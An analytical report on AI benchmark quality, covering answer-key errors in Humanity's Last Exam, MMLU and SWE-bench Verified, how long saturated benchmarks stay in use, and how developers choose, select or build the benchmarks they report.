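The choice of benchmarks can also make obscure ones look better than they are as a group. Developers might report a benchmark either because everyone else does or because they think it is unusually good. Little-known benchmarks would then enter the sample mostly on merit, while famous ones would enter regardless of quality. The obscure benchmarks in the sample would therefore be better than obscure benchmarks in general, making popularity look like a weaker sign of quality. ZeroBench may be one of these unusually good obscure benchmarks.

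Published scores are also selective. If companies leave out results that make their models look bad, the remaining scores will be too high and the benchmark will seem to have less headroom than it does. The effect could be larger for obscure benchmarks, since omitting one attracts less attention than omitting a test that every competitor reports. None of the studies measured this.

### Why "uninformative" does not mean "worse"

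Even if popularity is a poor guide to quality, popular benchmarks aren't necessarily worse. The Health Index gives no support for the idea that less popular benchmarks are usually better, since popularity has a slightly positive correlation with discrimination and about zero correlation with headroom. The best evidence that popular benchmarks are worse is that heavily cited ones are more saturated, but that difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for age.

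A developer would gain a lot of headroom by replacing AIME 2025 with ZeroBench, but replacing it with DocVQA would lose most of the little headroom AIME 2025 has left and much of its power to separate models. Both alternatives are obscure, so obscurity does not help the developer choose between them. The developer would learn more from the leading models' scores, the number of items and the answer key.

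There is even less evidence about construct validity, because none of these studies measured it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that people adopted HumanEval and its usual metric, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts at a program passes the tests), because they were convenient and looked reasonable, since nobody had rigorously validated either. A benchmark can therefore become popular without evidence that it is valid. But obscure benchmarks often lack that evidence too, so this example doesn't show that they are more valid than popular ones.

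A better comparison would start with a random sample of all published benchmarks, including those that no company has reported scores on. Researchers would run the same models on every benchmark in the sample, have experts check some of the items, and test whether the scores predict performance on other tasks. This would be expensive but realistic, since Desai and colleagues have already run dozens of models on dozens of benchmarks. The comparison would also no longer depend on scores that companies choose to publish.

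## What happens when errors are found in a popular benchmark?

Researchers have checked the items in Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU and SWE-bench Verified for answer-key errors and found many faulty ones in each. All three were among the ten most popular benchmarks of 2025.

### How a wrong answer key changes a score

Suppose that 50 of a test's 1,000 items have the wrong official answer. A model that answers every question correctly is marked wrong on those 50 and scores 95%. To score 97%, a model has to give the same wrong answer as the key on at least 20 of them.

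A model can match a wrong official answer by chance, since a random guess among four options will pick it a quarter of the time. The model may also have learned the same misconception as the person who wrote the question. Contamination is more worrying, because a model that has memorised the answer key also gets credit for repeating the key's errors.

If e is the share of wrong keys, a is the model's accuracy on the other items and m is the share of wrong keys it matches, then

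score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

Wrong answer keys do more damage as models improve. This table assumes that 5% of the keys are wrong and that the model never matches one of them.

| Accuracy on sound items | Score | Share of lost points due to wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 72% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

On this test, most of a weak model's failures are real mistakes, but most of a strong model's are correct answers marked wrong. Progress also becomes harder to see, because a model that halves its real error rate from 2% to 1% loses only 14% fewer points. If the model with 98% accuracy had memorised all 50 wrong answers in the key, it would score 98.1% and beat a model that was always right.

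### Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its agents on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam and noticed that some of the official answers looked wrong. It then checked the answers using human experts and AI tools, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes. In July 2025, it reported that 29% (± 3.7) of the text-only questions in these subjects had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

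One question was which noble gas made up the smallest share of Earth's matter in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not behave like a noble gas, and isn't in published lists of Earth's noble gases.

Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the benchmark. If the 29% rate held for all of those questions, the conflicts would affect about 5% of the whole test. FutureHouse's review did not cover the other subjects, including mathematics, which is the largest.

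The way the makers collected questions probably let in many of the errors. Contributors could submit only questions that leading models got wrong. This rule keeps out easy questions, but it also favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. In a 2026 *Nature* article, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the test's makers (the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium) report more than 70,000 attempted submissions, of which about 13,000 passed this filter. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%.

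Human reviewers then cut the number of questions much further, but they were not well placed to catch these errors. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the first paper on the benchmark, reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. The benchmark's makers later paid people to report mistakes.

They answered FutureHouse in a revised version of that paper and then in the 2026 *Nature* article. Before releasing the test, they had asked students from leading American universities to solve two samples of 200 questions, and had fixed or removed faulty items between rounds. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the final public answers. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counted as a disagreement.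 The higher figure is close to FutureHouse's estimate.

The two sides differ partly over what counts as an error. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI argue that one reviewer is not enough, because reviewers sometimes overlooked an old paper that supported the official answer. That is a good reason to let the question's author reply, though an author may also talk reviewers out of a valid objection. The makers add that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience and are hard to confirm in the literature. Answers that outsiders can't confirm are almost as much trouble for the test's users as wrong ones, and they are hard to reconcile with the article's claim that every answer is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

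Errors on this scale mattered less when scores were low. If all the disputed answers (15.4%) were wrong, they would explain at most about a fifth of the points GPT-5 lost when it scored 25.3%, but up to 60% of the points Claude Fable 5.2 lost when it scored 74.2% with tools. A perfect model would then score 84.6%, so Fable could gain only about 10 more points instead of 26. The makers expected models to reach such a limit eventually and promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to move to.

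Researchers at Alibaba have since produced their own corrected version, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They had outside experts check every question, answer and worked solution, and had several leading models attempt each item eight times to see whether the results agreed with the answer key. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for the items that looked fixable, and Alibaba's reviewers made the final decision. Of the 2,500 items, they accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

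This doesn't mean that nearly three-quarters of the official answers were wrong, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring, and the reviewers could not settle the uncertain items. The change in scores gives a better estimate of how many items had a changed question or answer. For seven models, accuracy on the text-only questions rose by 8 to 12 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had changed. Only those items could affect the total, so dividing the first gain by the second gives their share of the text-only questions. For GPT-5.2, the share is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and for the others it is between 24% and 29%. So about a quarter of the text-only items had a new question or answer, though some of these changes only corrected notation.

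Correcting the faults raised some models' scores more than others'. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5 points and Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8, which narrowed the gap between them from 15.5 points to 11.8, but the order of the models stayed the same.

Because models helped to identify suspicious items, the new key may be biased towards answers that models tend to give, which would also raise their scores. Zhai and colleagues cite the models' stated confidence as evidence that the corrections are sound. On the revised items, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and how often it is right, fell from 63 to 28. That would happen if the model had been right and the old key wrong, but also if confident models had swayed the reviewers.

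At least one of the published corrections is debatable. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose text, which the main model accepts or rejects. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the draft and main models are identical. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips perform the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who has run such a system could reasonably prefer the original answer.

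The test remained in use despite all this. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the test's mentions in 2025 release announcements came after FutureHouse published its review. OpenAI and Anthropic were still reporting scores on it in autumn 2026.

### MMLU

MMLU had been in use for nearly four years when Gema and colleagues published *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). They checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects by hand, labelling each question as sound or with the type of error it contained. They confirmed errors against the question's original source where they could find it. They estimate that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, or roughly 900 of the 14,079. The errors were unevenly spread, affecting 57% of the virology questions they checked.

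A model's virology score is therefore a poor measure of its knowledge of viruses. The overall score is more robust, but leading models now get more than 90% on MMLU, so the 6.5% error rate is about as large as the apparent room for improvement. The errors include unclear questions as well as wrong answer keys, and a model can still get credit on an unclear question, so 93.5% is only a rough ceiling.

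The hand-checked questions form a new set called MMLU-Redux. Gema and colleagues did not initially replace the old answer keys with their annotators' suggested answers, so users could see which questions to distrust but did not have a corrected set. They also tried to use the error labels to repair MMLU automatically and found this difficult. About 60% of the original test remained unchecked.

Outsiders did the work of correcting MMLU. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, went on to help lead Humanity's Last Exam, and the *Nature* article on that test gives saturation as the reason for replacing benchmarks like MMLU. A harder test addresses saturation, but the later audits showed that it can have more errors than the test it replaces.

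In 2025, the year after the audit, MMLU was still the tenth most popular benchmark in release announcements. Baack and colleagues rank it first in popularity for fully open-source models and sixth for open-weight ones, but thirty-fifth for closed models. Developers of closed models may have dropped it because of the errors, but they had at least as good a reason in that it left little room for higher scores.

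### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to repair a faulty benchmark. In the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model has to fix problems reported in 12 public Python projects. A program then checks each fix by running tests the model can't see, but some of these tests rejected fixes that worked. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and published the 500 that passed in August 2024.

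By early 2026, progress on the repaired version had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

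The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests looks for a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics function, but the tests cover three.
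- The other 7 had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were chosen because a model often failed them. The 82 faulty problems among them are 16.4% of the whole test. The engineers did not audit the other 362 problems, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests must accept at least one solution. A model that failed all 82 faulty problems could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

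GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A capable programmer without that memory would probably have failed, so the result reflects recall more than skill.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The results are good evidence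 that all three models were trained on some of the problems, but they don't show how many points this added to any model's score.

OpenAI was criticising its own repaired version, SWE-bench Verified. It stopped reporting scores on it, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which had shown fewer and milder signs of contamination under the same method.

It is hard to tell whether other developers took this advice. Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 leaves out SWE-bench Verified, but it also leaves out nearly all the other popular tests of 2025, so Anthropic might have dropped it anyway. One company's table also isn't evidence of what Google or the Chinese developers did.

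The history of this benchmark shows that a repaired benchmark can still contain many errors. Three experts had approved each problem, but at least one in six problems was still faulty. The faults became obvious only when models could solve most of the other problems.

### Does criticism change what developers report?

Baack and colleagues conclude from Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU that criticism of a benchmark's quality doesn't seem to affect its popularity much. They may be right, but the 60% figure is weak evidence for this. FutureHouse's review came out in July, so even if developers had mentioned Humanity's Last Exam at a constant rate all year, 42% to 50% of the mentions would have come after the review. The test was also new that January, and developers need time to adopt a new test, so its use was likely to rise in the second half of the year anyway. The criticism could have slowed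 that rise without stopping it.

A better study would compare Humanity's Last Exam with tests of similar age and early popularity that nobody had publicly criticised. Suppose the exam appeared in 15% of releases before July and 30% afterwards. If the comparison tests also rose from 15% to 30%, the review probably made no difference. If they rose from 15% to 45%, the review may have reduced the exam's later use by a third. These numbers are invented, but anyone could calculate the real ones from Baack and colleagues' data.

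Comparison tests would need to be chosen carefully. SWE-bench Verified had a head start of several months because OpenAI dates it to August 2024, although Baack and colleagues count it among the benchmarks published in 2025. The comparison would also need several benchmarks criticised at different times, since something else might have happened to a single benchmark in the month it was criticised.

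Following individual developers would also help. A company that already reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam could have dropped it after July, switched to FutureHouse's checked questions, or added a warning about the errors. Any of these would show that the company had taken notice, but a count of mentions may miss the last two. Baack and colleagues generally merged variants of a benchmark under one name, which could hide a switch to a corrected version.

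MMLU and SWE-bench Verified are less useful for answering this question because their audits came when scores were already high and developers had other reasons to stop using them. Humanity's Last Exam is a better case because the best models were still scoring around 25% when FutureHouse published its review. Most of the points lost at that level reflected real failures, so a developer could know about the errors and still reasonably report the test. Reporting a score of 74% is much harder to justify, unless the developer used a corrected answer key.

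## How long do standard benchmarks stay in use after they are saturated?

Measuring how long a benchmark stays in use after it is saturated requires knowing when it stopped separating the best models and when people stopped reporting it. Few studies include both dates. Older studies show how reluctant researchers are to give up a familiar benchmark, and recent ones show which developers still report the old benchmarks.

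### BLEU in machine translation

The best-documented case is BLEU, a formula from 2002 for scoring machine translation. It compares a program's translation with a human one and gives credit for matching words and phrases. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 conference papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared at least two translation systems. Of these, 98.8% reported BLEU, and 74.3% relied on it alone, with no other metric or human evaluation. Among the papers from 2019 and 2020, 82.1% relied on BLEU alone.

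Researchers had described BLEU's limitations in print by 2006, and between 2010 and 2020 they proposed at least 108 new metrics, which agreed better with human judgements than BLEU did. Yet outside the papers that proposed them, 89% of the new metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the same conferences. Only two, RIBES and chrF, appeared in more than two papers.

The choice of metric could change which system won. In a 2020 competition to translate Japanese news into English, the NiuTrans system scored 26.6 on BLEU and Tohoku-AIP-NTT scored 25.5, a statistically significant difference. On chrF, Tohoku-AIP-NTT led by 0.536 to 0.535, too small a gap to separate them, and human judges ranked it first. For Chinese news, the system the judges ranked first came fourth on BLEU, though only 0.3 points behind the leader.

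BLEU is a metric rather than a benchmark, because it has a scoring rule but no fixed items. It is still relevant here because it served as a standard baseline for comparing new systems with old ones. If anything, it should have been easier to replace than a benchmark, since replacing a benchmark means running every model on new items. SacreBLEU, a program that calculates BLEU in a standard way, also calculates another metric, chrF, so adding it took little work.

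The comparisons with older systems were also less reliable than they looked. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of the papers copied scores from earlier work, even though preparing the text differently can change a score. When Marie and colleagues standardised the punctuation and split the text into smaller units before scoring, the BLEU score for one set of translations rose from 25.5 to 27.8. This increase is more than twice the gap between NiuTrans and the Tohoku system.

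BLEU is an imperfect parallel to saturated benchmarks, because its weakness was limited agreement with human judges, not a lack of room for higher scores. Marie and colleagues also consider it a valid metric when researchers use it properly. Their review shows that a standard can stay in use for more than a decade after experts published its faults and proposed better alternatives. The review ends in 2020, so it can't show whether translation researchers have changed their habits since.

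### Concentration on a few datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, looked beyond translation to see whether machine-learning researchers were relying on fewer datasets. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers, datasets and results, and grouped 26,691 papers by task, such as sentiment analysis or facial recognition. For each of 133 tasks, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one:

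G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs, in both directions) / (2n² × average x) × n / (n − 1)

Here x is the number of times papers use a dataset, and n is the number of datasets. Suppose a task has four datasets, and papers use one of them seven times and the others once each. The differences add up to 36, and 2n² times the average is 80. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.45, and the last factor, a correction for small samples, raises this to 0.60. By 2020, the median coefficient across tasks was also 0.60, so dataset use in a typical task was about as unequal as in this example.

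After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker for language tasks, where even its direction depended on the statistical model they used. The finding is therefore least certain for the tasks most like today's language-model benchmarks.

Concentration also doesn't imply persistence, since researchers could all move to a dataset released last year. The study also found that in most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets made for a different task, even though researchers in most tasks had created more datasets than they had borrowed. Researchers often seem to prefer a familiar dataset to one built for their purpose, though this doesn't show that the familiar one had saturated.

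### How benchmarks stall and disappear

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, came closer to measuring saturation. They used the same catalogue to track record scores on 3,765 vision and language benchmarks.

Most benchmarks are unlikely to stay in use too long because few people ever use them. Only 51% of benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets, the most popular 10% appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined.

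The researchers took 1,079 curves of record scores, each with at least five results spread over at least a year, and sorted them by shape. Of these, 460 (43%) rose steadily, 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off, and 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat before a late jump. The percentages are of curves rather than benchmarks because some of the 654 benchmarks had several metrics.

A curve can level off because scores have reached the ceiling, because methods have stopped improving, or because researchers have lost interest. Ott and colleagues group all three cases together, whereas Akhtar and colleagues separate stagnation from saturation. Flat curves often start rising again, as the 241 late jumps show, so the 35% probably includes many tests that had not reached their ceiling.

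Ott and colleagues also recorded when benchmarks fell out of use, calling a benchmark "disbanded" once it had no further results. Very few were disbanded before 2020, but the number then rose and was highest in 2021. The data end soon afterwards, so some of those benchmarks may have received new results later.

The catalogue also misses many results. The researchers checked 365 papers that cited a sample of 20 datasets, found 14 with record scores, and estimated that the catalogue covered about a third of all papers with such scores. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 54%. Missing results can make a rising curve look flat, which would exaggerate saturation. They can also make an active benchmark look abandoned, so the finding that researchers abandoned few benchmarks before 2020 is probably sound.

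Progress on a benchmark can stall soon after it looks steady. Ott and colleagues chose ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as their example of continuous growth. But the best ImageNet accuracy, 91% in 2021, rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, an interview about the university's yearly AI Index. Gains were so small on most of the benchmarks examined that the AI Index team left some out of its report.

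### Older tests in model reports of 2025 and 2026

For language models, Zhu and colleagues traced when seven tests widely regarded as saturated appeared in recent model reports. The seven include MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. As a group, they had become less common in recent reports on frontier models. This is partly because of how the researchers chose the tests, since one reason for calling a test saturated was that a stronger successor had replaced it.

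Their counts for individual tests are more useful because they also help estimate how capable the models behind each count are. Squaring a test's adoption score gives the share of all 117 models' total capability that belongs to the models with a score on that test. Dividing this share by the fraction of models that reported a score gives the average capability of those models, where 1 is the average for all 117.

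| Benchmark | Models with a score | Share of models | Share of capability | Average capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56 | 48% | 59% | 1.24 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74 | 63% | 67% | 1.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47 | 40% | 33% | 0.82 |
| MATH-500 | 14 | 12% | 8% | 0.66 |
| MMLU | 21 | 18% | 11% | 0.59 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 3% | 2% | 0.47 |
| HumanEval | 4 | 3% | 2% | 0.44 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 9% | 4% | 0.44 |

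Models with scores on the five older tests were well below average in estimated capability, while those with scores on Humanity's Last Exam were above it. This could be because developers of the strongest models drop saturated tests first, or it could be an effect of timing. A model from January 2025 would look weak beside one from April 2026, and its developer might have reported MMLU simply because the test was more common then. The estimates are also adjusted downward for models with few published scores, which may put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The figures for HumanEval and HellaSwag rest on only four models each.

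These counts also understate how much the old problems are still used. Seven models have scores on HumanEval+, which keeps HumanEval's programming problems but checks the answers more strictly. Nine have scores on MBPP+, a stricter version of another old programming test, compared with four on the original MBPP.

In the tally of 2025 release announcements, MMLU ranked first for fully open-source models but thirty-fifth for closed ones, which supports the same conclusion. Timing is less likely to explain this difference because all the announcements came out in the same year.

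### The tests that Indian developers report

The August 2026 study *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* offers a more recent comparison. Its frontier group is GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and a second group has three models closer in size to the Indian ones. The table gives each group's best published score as a percentage. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web.

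| Benchmark | Frontier models | Models of comparable size | Indian models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | none | none | 98.6 |
| MBPP | none | none | 92.7 |
| HumanEval | none | none | 92.1 |
| MMLU | none | none | 90.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 91.6 | none | 81.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.6 | none | 71.7 |
| BrowseComp | 91.2 | 77.1 | 49.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | 46.0 | 11.2 |

The Indian models' four highest scores are all on tests that nobody in the other two groups reports. On the other four tests, they trail the frontier by 10 to 54 points. Someone who read only an Indian developer's MMLU and MATH-500 results could badly misjudge how close its models are to the frontier.

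Model size alone doesn't explain which developers still use the old tests, because the three models of comparable size have no scores on them either. The type of developer may matter more. Two of the three, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, come from companies much larger than the Indian ones. But three models are too few to settle the question, and their sizes are only roughly comparable. They use about 12 billion to 41 billion parameters at a time, while Sarvam-105B, the largest Indian model in the study, uses 10.3 billion.

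Every Indian score in the table comes from one company, Sarvam AI. Ten of the twelve organisations developing models with Indian government support had published no standard results in the areas the study covers. Krutrim-2, from a company outside this group, also lacks a GPQA Diamond score, though it has scores on MMLU and HumanEval.

Param2, another Indian model, has scores on Hindi versions of MMLU and HellaSwag. The Hindi versions are a different case, because a test that is saturated in English may still distinguish between models in Hindi.

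These sources give fairly good evidence that leading developers drop saturated tests earlier than smaller developers do. The evidence that academics also keep them longer is older and less direct, because the BLEU review and the two studies of Papers With Code cover years before 2023, and the recent counts cover model releases, not research papers. The recent counts also leave out the test suites that outside researchers run on small open models, where GSM8K or HellaSwag could still be common.

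These sources also don't give a typical lifespan. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies on AI evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap* but chose not to estimate how long benchmarks take to be replaced. MMLU gives a rough idea. In 2024, Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard, partly because models had reached human level on MMLU. MMLU was still the tenth most popular benchmark in the announcements of 2025, and the comparison still included Indian developers' MMLU scores in August 2026. It stayed in use for at least a year after Hugging Face's change, and for about two years among some smaller developers. Human-level scores are not the same as saturation, so the count could reasonably start later.

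### Why a missing score doesn't prove saturation

The study of Indian models attributes the absence of MMLU and MATH-500 scores from frontier developers largely to saturation, but warns that scores can be missing for other reasons. A developer may not have run the test, perhaps because of the cost, or may have kept the result private. It may also have left out a result that did not suit its marketing, or the test may not apply to the model.

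A missing score doesn't necessarily mean that a benchmark is saturated. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in the study on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, at 79.2%, but the study found no published score for it on DeepSWE, another software test. The best DeepSWE score was 73.0%, which left plenty of room for improvement, so saturation is an unlikely reason for the gap. None of the models in the study had a score on LAB-Bench or ProteinGym, two tests of scientific ability, either. In a table of results, these gaps look the same as the frontier models' missing MMLU scores.

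A test can also remain in use after it disappears from public reports. Zhu and colleagues note that their counts miss private evaluations. For example, a developer may still run MMLU on every new model without publishing the result.

Explicit statements are better evidence. Vals AI labels AIME as saturated, whereas OpenAI's main reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified were faulty tests and contamination.

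## Who gains from reporting a saturated or flawed benchmark?

An old benchmark may stay in use because it benefits the developers who report scores, the researchers who publish comparisons, the people who made the test, or the journalists, buyers, investors and regulators who read the results. Researchers have measured only a few of these benefits. Some of the others are supported by a statement from somebody involved, and the rest are conjecture.

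### What developers gain from a familiar test

In December 2023, Google's chief executive said that a version of the company's Gemini model had scored 90.0% on MMLU. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg soon quoted a score of about 82 for Llama. *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, a 2024 investigation by The Markup, reports that companies want such scores to impress investors, fellow researchers and consumers. A Google spokesperson told the outlet that academic benchmarks help researchers see the company's progress in the context of the wider field. Both explanations are claims about motives, and neither includes an estimate of how much business a score on a familiar benchmark brings in.

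A saturated test is probably most useful to a developer that is behind. For example, its models can score close to the leaders' on MMLU even if they are far behind on Humanity's Last Exam. The leaders benefit more from tests that show their lead, which would explain why they drop saturated tests first. This is conjecture, and smaller developers may keep reporting old tests because they have less money for new ones.

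Errors in the answer key usually lower a good model's score, so the developer of a strong model has a reason to expose them, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

### Choosing which results to show

Developers also gain from choosing which results to publish. Suppose two equally good models would each score 70% on each of twenty tests if there were no noise, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, typical of a test with about 230 items. The developer of one model runs both on all twenty tests and publishes the five on which its own model has the largest lead.

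The standard error of each lead is √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 points. In twenty random draws from a bell curve, the five largest are on average 1.87, 1.41, 1.13, 0.92 and 0.75 standard errors above the mean, or 1.21 taken together. That gives

average published lead = 1.21 × 4.24 ≈ 5.1 points.

A reader who didn't know about the other fifteen tests would calculate a standard error of 4.24 / √5 = 1.9 points for the average lead and conclude that the lead was almost certainly real. But if the developer repeated the same five tests with new questions, the expected lead would be zero, even though every score it reported was correct.

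Models have different strengths, so some of a developer's best results will reflect real ability in those subjects. Selecting those results misleads readers only if they assume the model would do equally well in the subjects left out.

*GardenBench* (2026) describes the same opportunity for selective reporting and adds that outside testers have sometimes reported lower scores than the developers did. Different test settings could also cause the lower scores. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts more direct evidence, though it is one person's account of one release. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

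### What the choice was worth on Chatbot Arena

The best measurements of selective reporting come from Chatbot Arena, which isn't strictly a benchmark because voters supply the questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let some developers test several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard and Google had 10.

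To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Cohere, which took part in the experiment, competes on the same leaderboard, but the identical copies' scores show that luck alone made a difference of several places.

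The gain grows with the number of versions. Each of the identical copies had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 10.7. The best of 27 identical copies would on average score about two standard errors, or 21 points, too high. The researchers report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary but about 50 points from twenty in their main text, which makes their simulation harder to use.

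The site's operators rejected the criticism. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that every developer may test several versions and that the bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators also argued that it is "a positive thing" if such testing helps developers meet users' preferences. They are right that a lucky early score doesn't last, but it is the score a company can quote when it launches the model.

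New votes also don't help if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. In April 2025, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry had been customised to appeal to voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Under rules dated 30 April 2026, Arena requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This prevents developers from swapping models, but they can still try many versions and release the one with the luckiest score.

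### How much hidden selection matters

Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a developer tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden versions a published lead could withstand. If 27 versions were no better than a rival and their leads varied independently, at least one would have a 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%, chance of passing a 5% significance test. Versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions, so the real risk is lower. In the cases Yang and Chen tried, 27 related versions needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

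They applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on Hugging Face's old leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant, even before allowing for hidden versions. One of the other three leads was no longer significant if the developer had tried as few as three versions. Hidden selection therefore hardly matters for most neighbouring models, because the lead could already be due to chance.

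*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found little sign that developers' choices of which benchmarks to report inflate scores in general. It used data collected by Epoch AI to estimate each model's capability twice, once from nine benchmarks that at least one of eight large developers had reported and once from ten that none had. The first estimate was higher by 0.12 units on average, about a fifth of a year's progress at the study's estimated rate. Random divisions of the same benchmarks often produced gaps as large (average p-value 0.22).

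This makes a very large effect unlikely, but the comparison is better at detecting developers who train their models for particular tests than those who hide bad results. Developers could not leave out scores from tests that Epoch AI ran itself. The study also counts a benchmark as reported if any developer ever reported it, even if all the others avoided it. With only 19 benchmarks, the study could easily miss a moderate effect.

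### Tests that developers make themselves

A developer can also influence the results by making the test. Baack and colleagues found that 36 of the 231 benchmarks in 2025 release announcements came wholly or partly from a developer that used them to rate its own models. OpenAI reported results on ten benchmarks of its own. Nineteen of the 36 (52.8%) came out in 2025. The study's counts imply that developers' own tests made up about 29% of the benchmarks published that year and about 10% of the older ones.

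The difference exaggerates how fast the practice is growing. A company can report its own test on the day it publishes it, while a university's test may take months to attract attention. Companies may also have stopped reporting some of their own older tests, which would then be missing from the count. The data cover only 2025 announcements, so they cannot show how many of their own tests companies reported in earlier years.

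People who work in industry also write many of the other benchmarks. They make up 43.9% of authors across all the benchmarks in the data, 49.3% across those published in 2025, and 64.5% across the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers reported.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a formal argument for why a company would want this influence. In the paper's model, a firm can pay to shift a benchmark towards what its own AI models do well, and it has more reason to pay when more depends on the score. Suppose model A gets 90% on coding and 60% on law, while model B gets 75% on both. On a test with equal numbers of coding and law questions, they tie at 75%. If A's developer makes a test with 70% coding questions, A scores 81% and B still scores 75%, even if every question is fair and the answer key is correct.

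The argument shows that companies have a motive, but not how often they act on it. That can be hard for outsiders to tell, as the case of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows. OpenAI paid for its creation and used it to advertise the o3 model at the end of 2024. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI and the benchmark's maker had agreed to keep their partnership secret until then, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the questions. None of this proves that OpenAI trained on the questions or that the questions favoured its models, but readers didn't know about the partnership and so couldn't take it into account.

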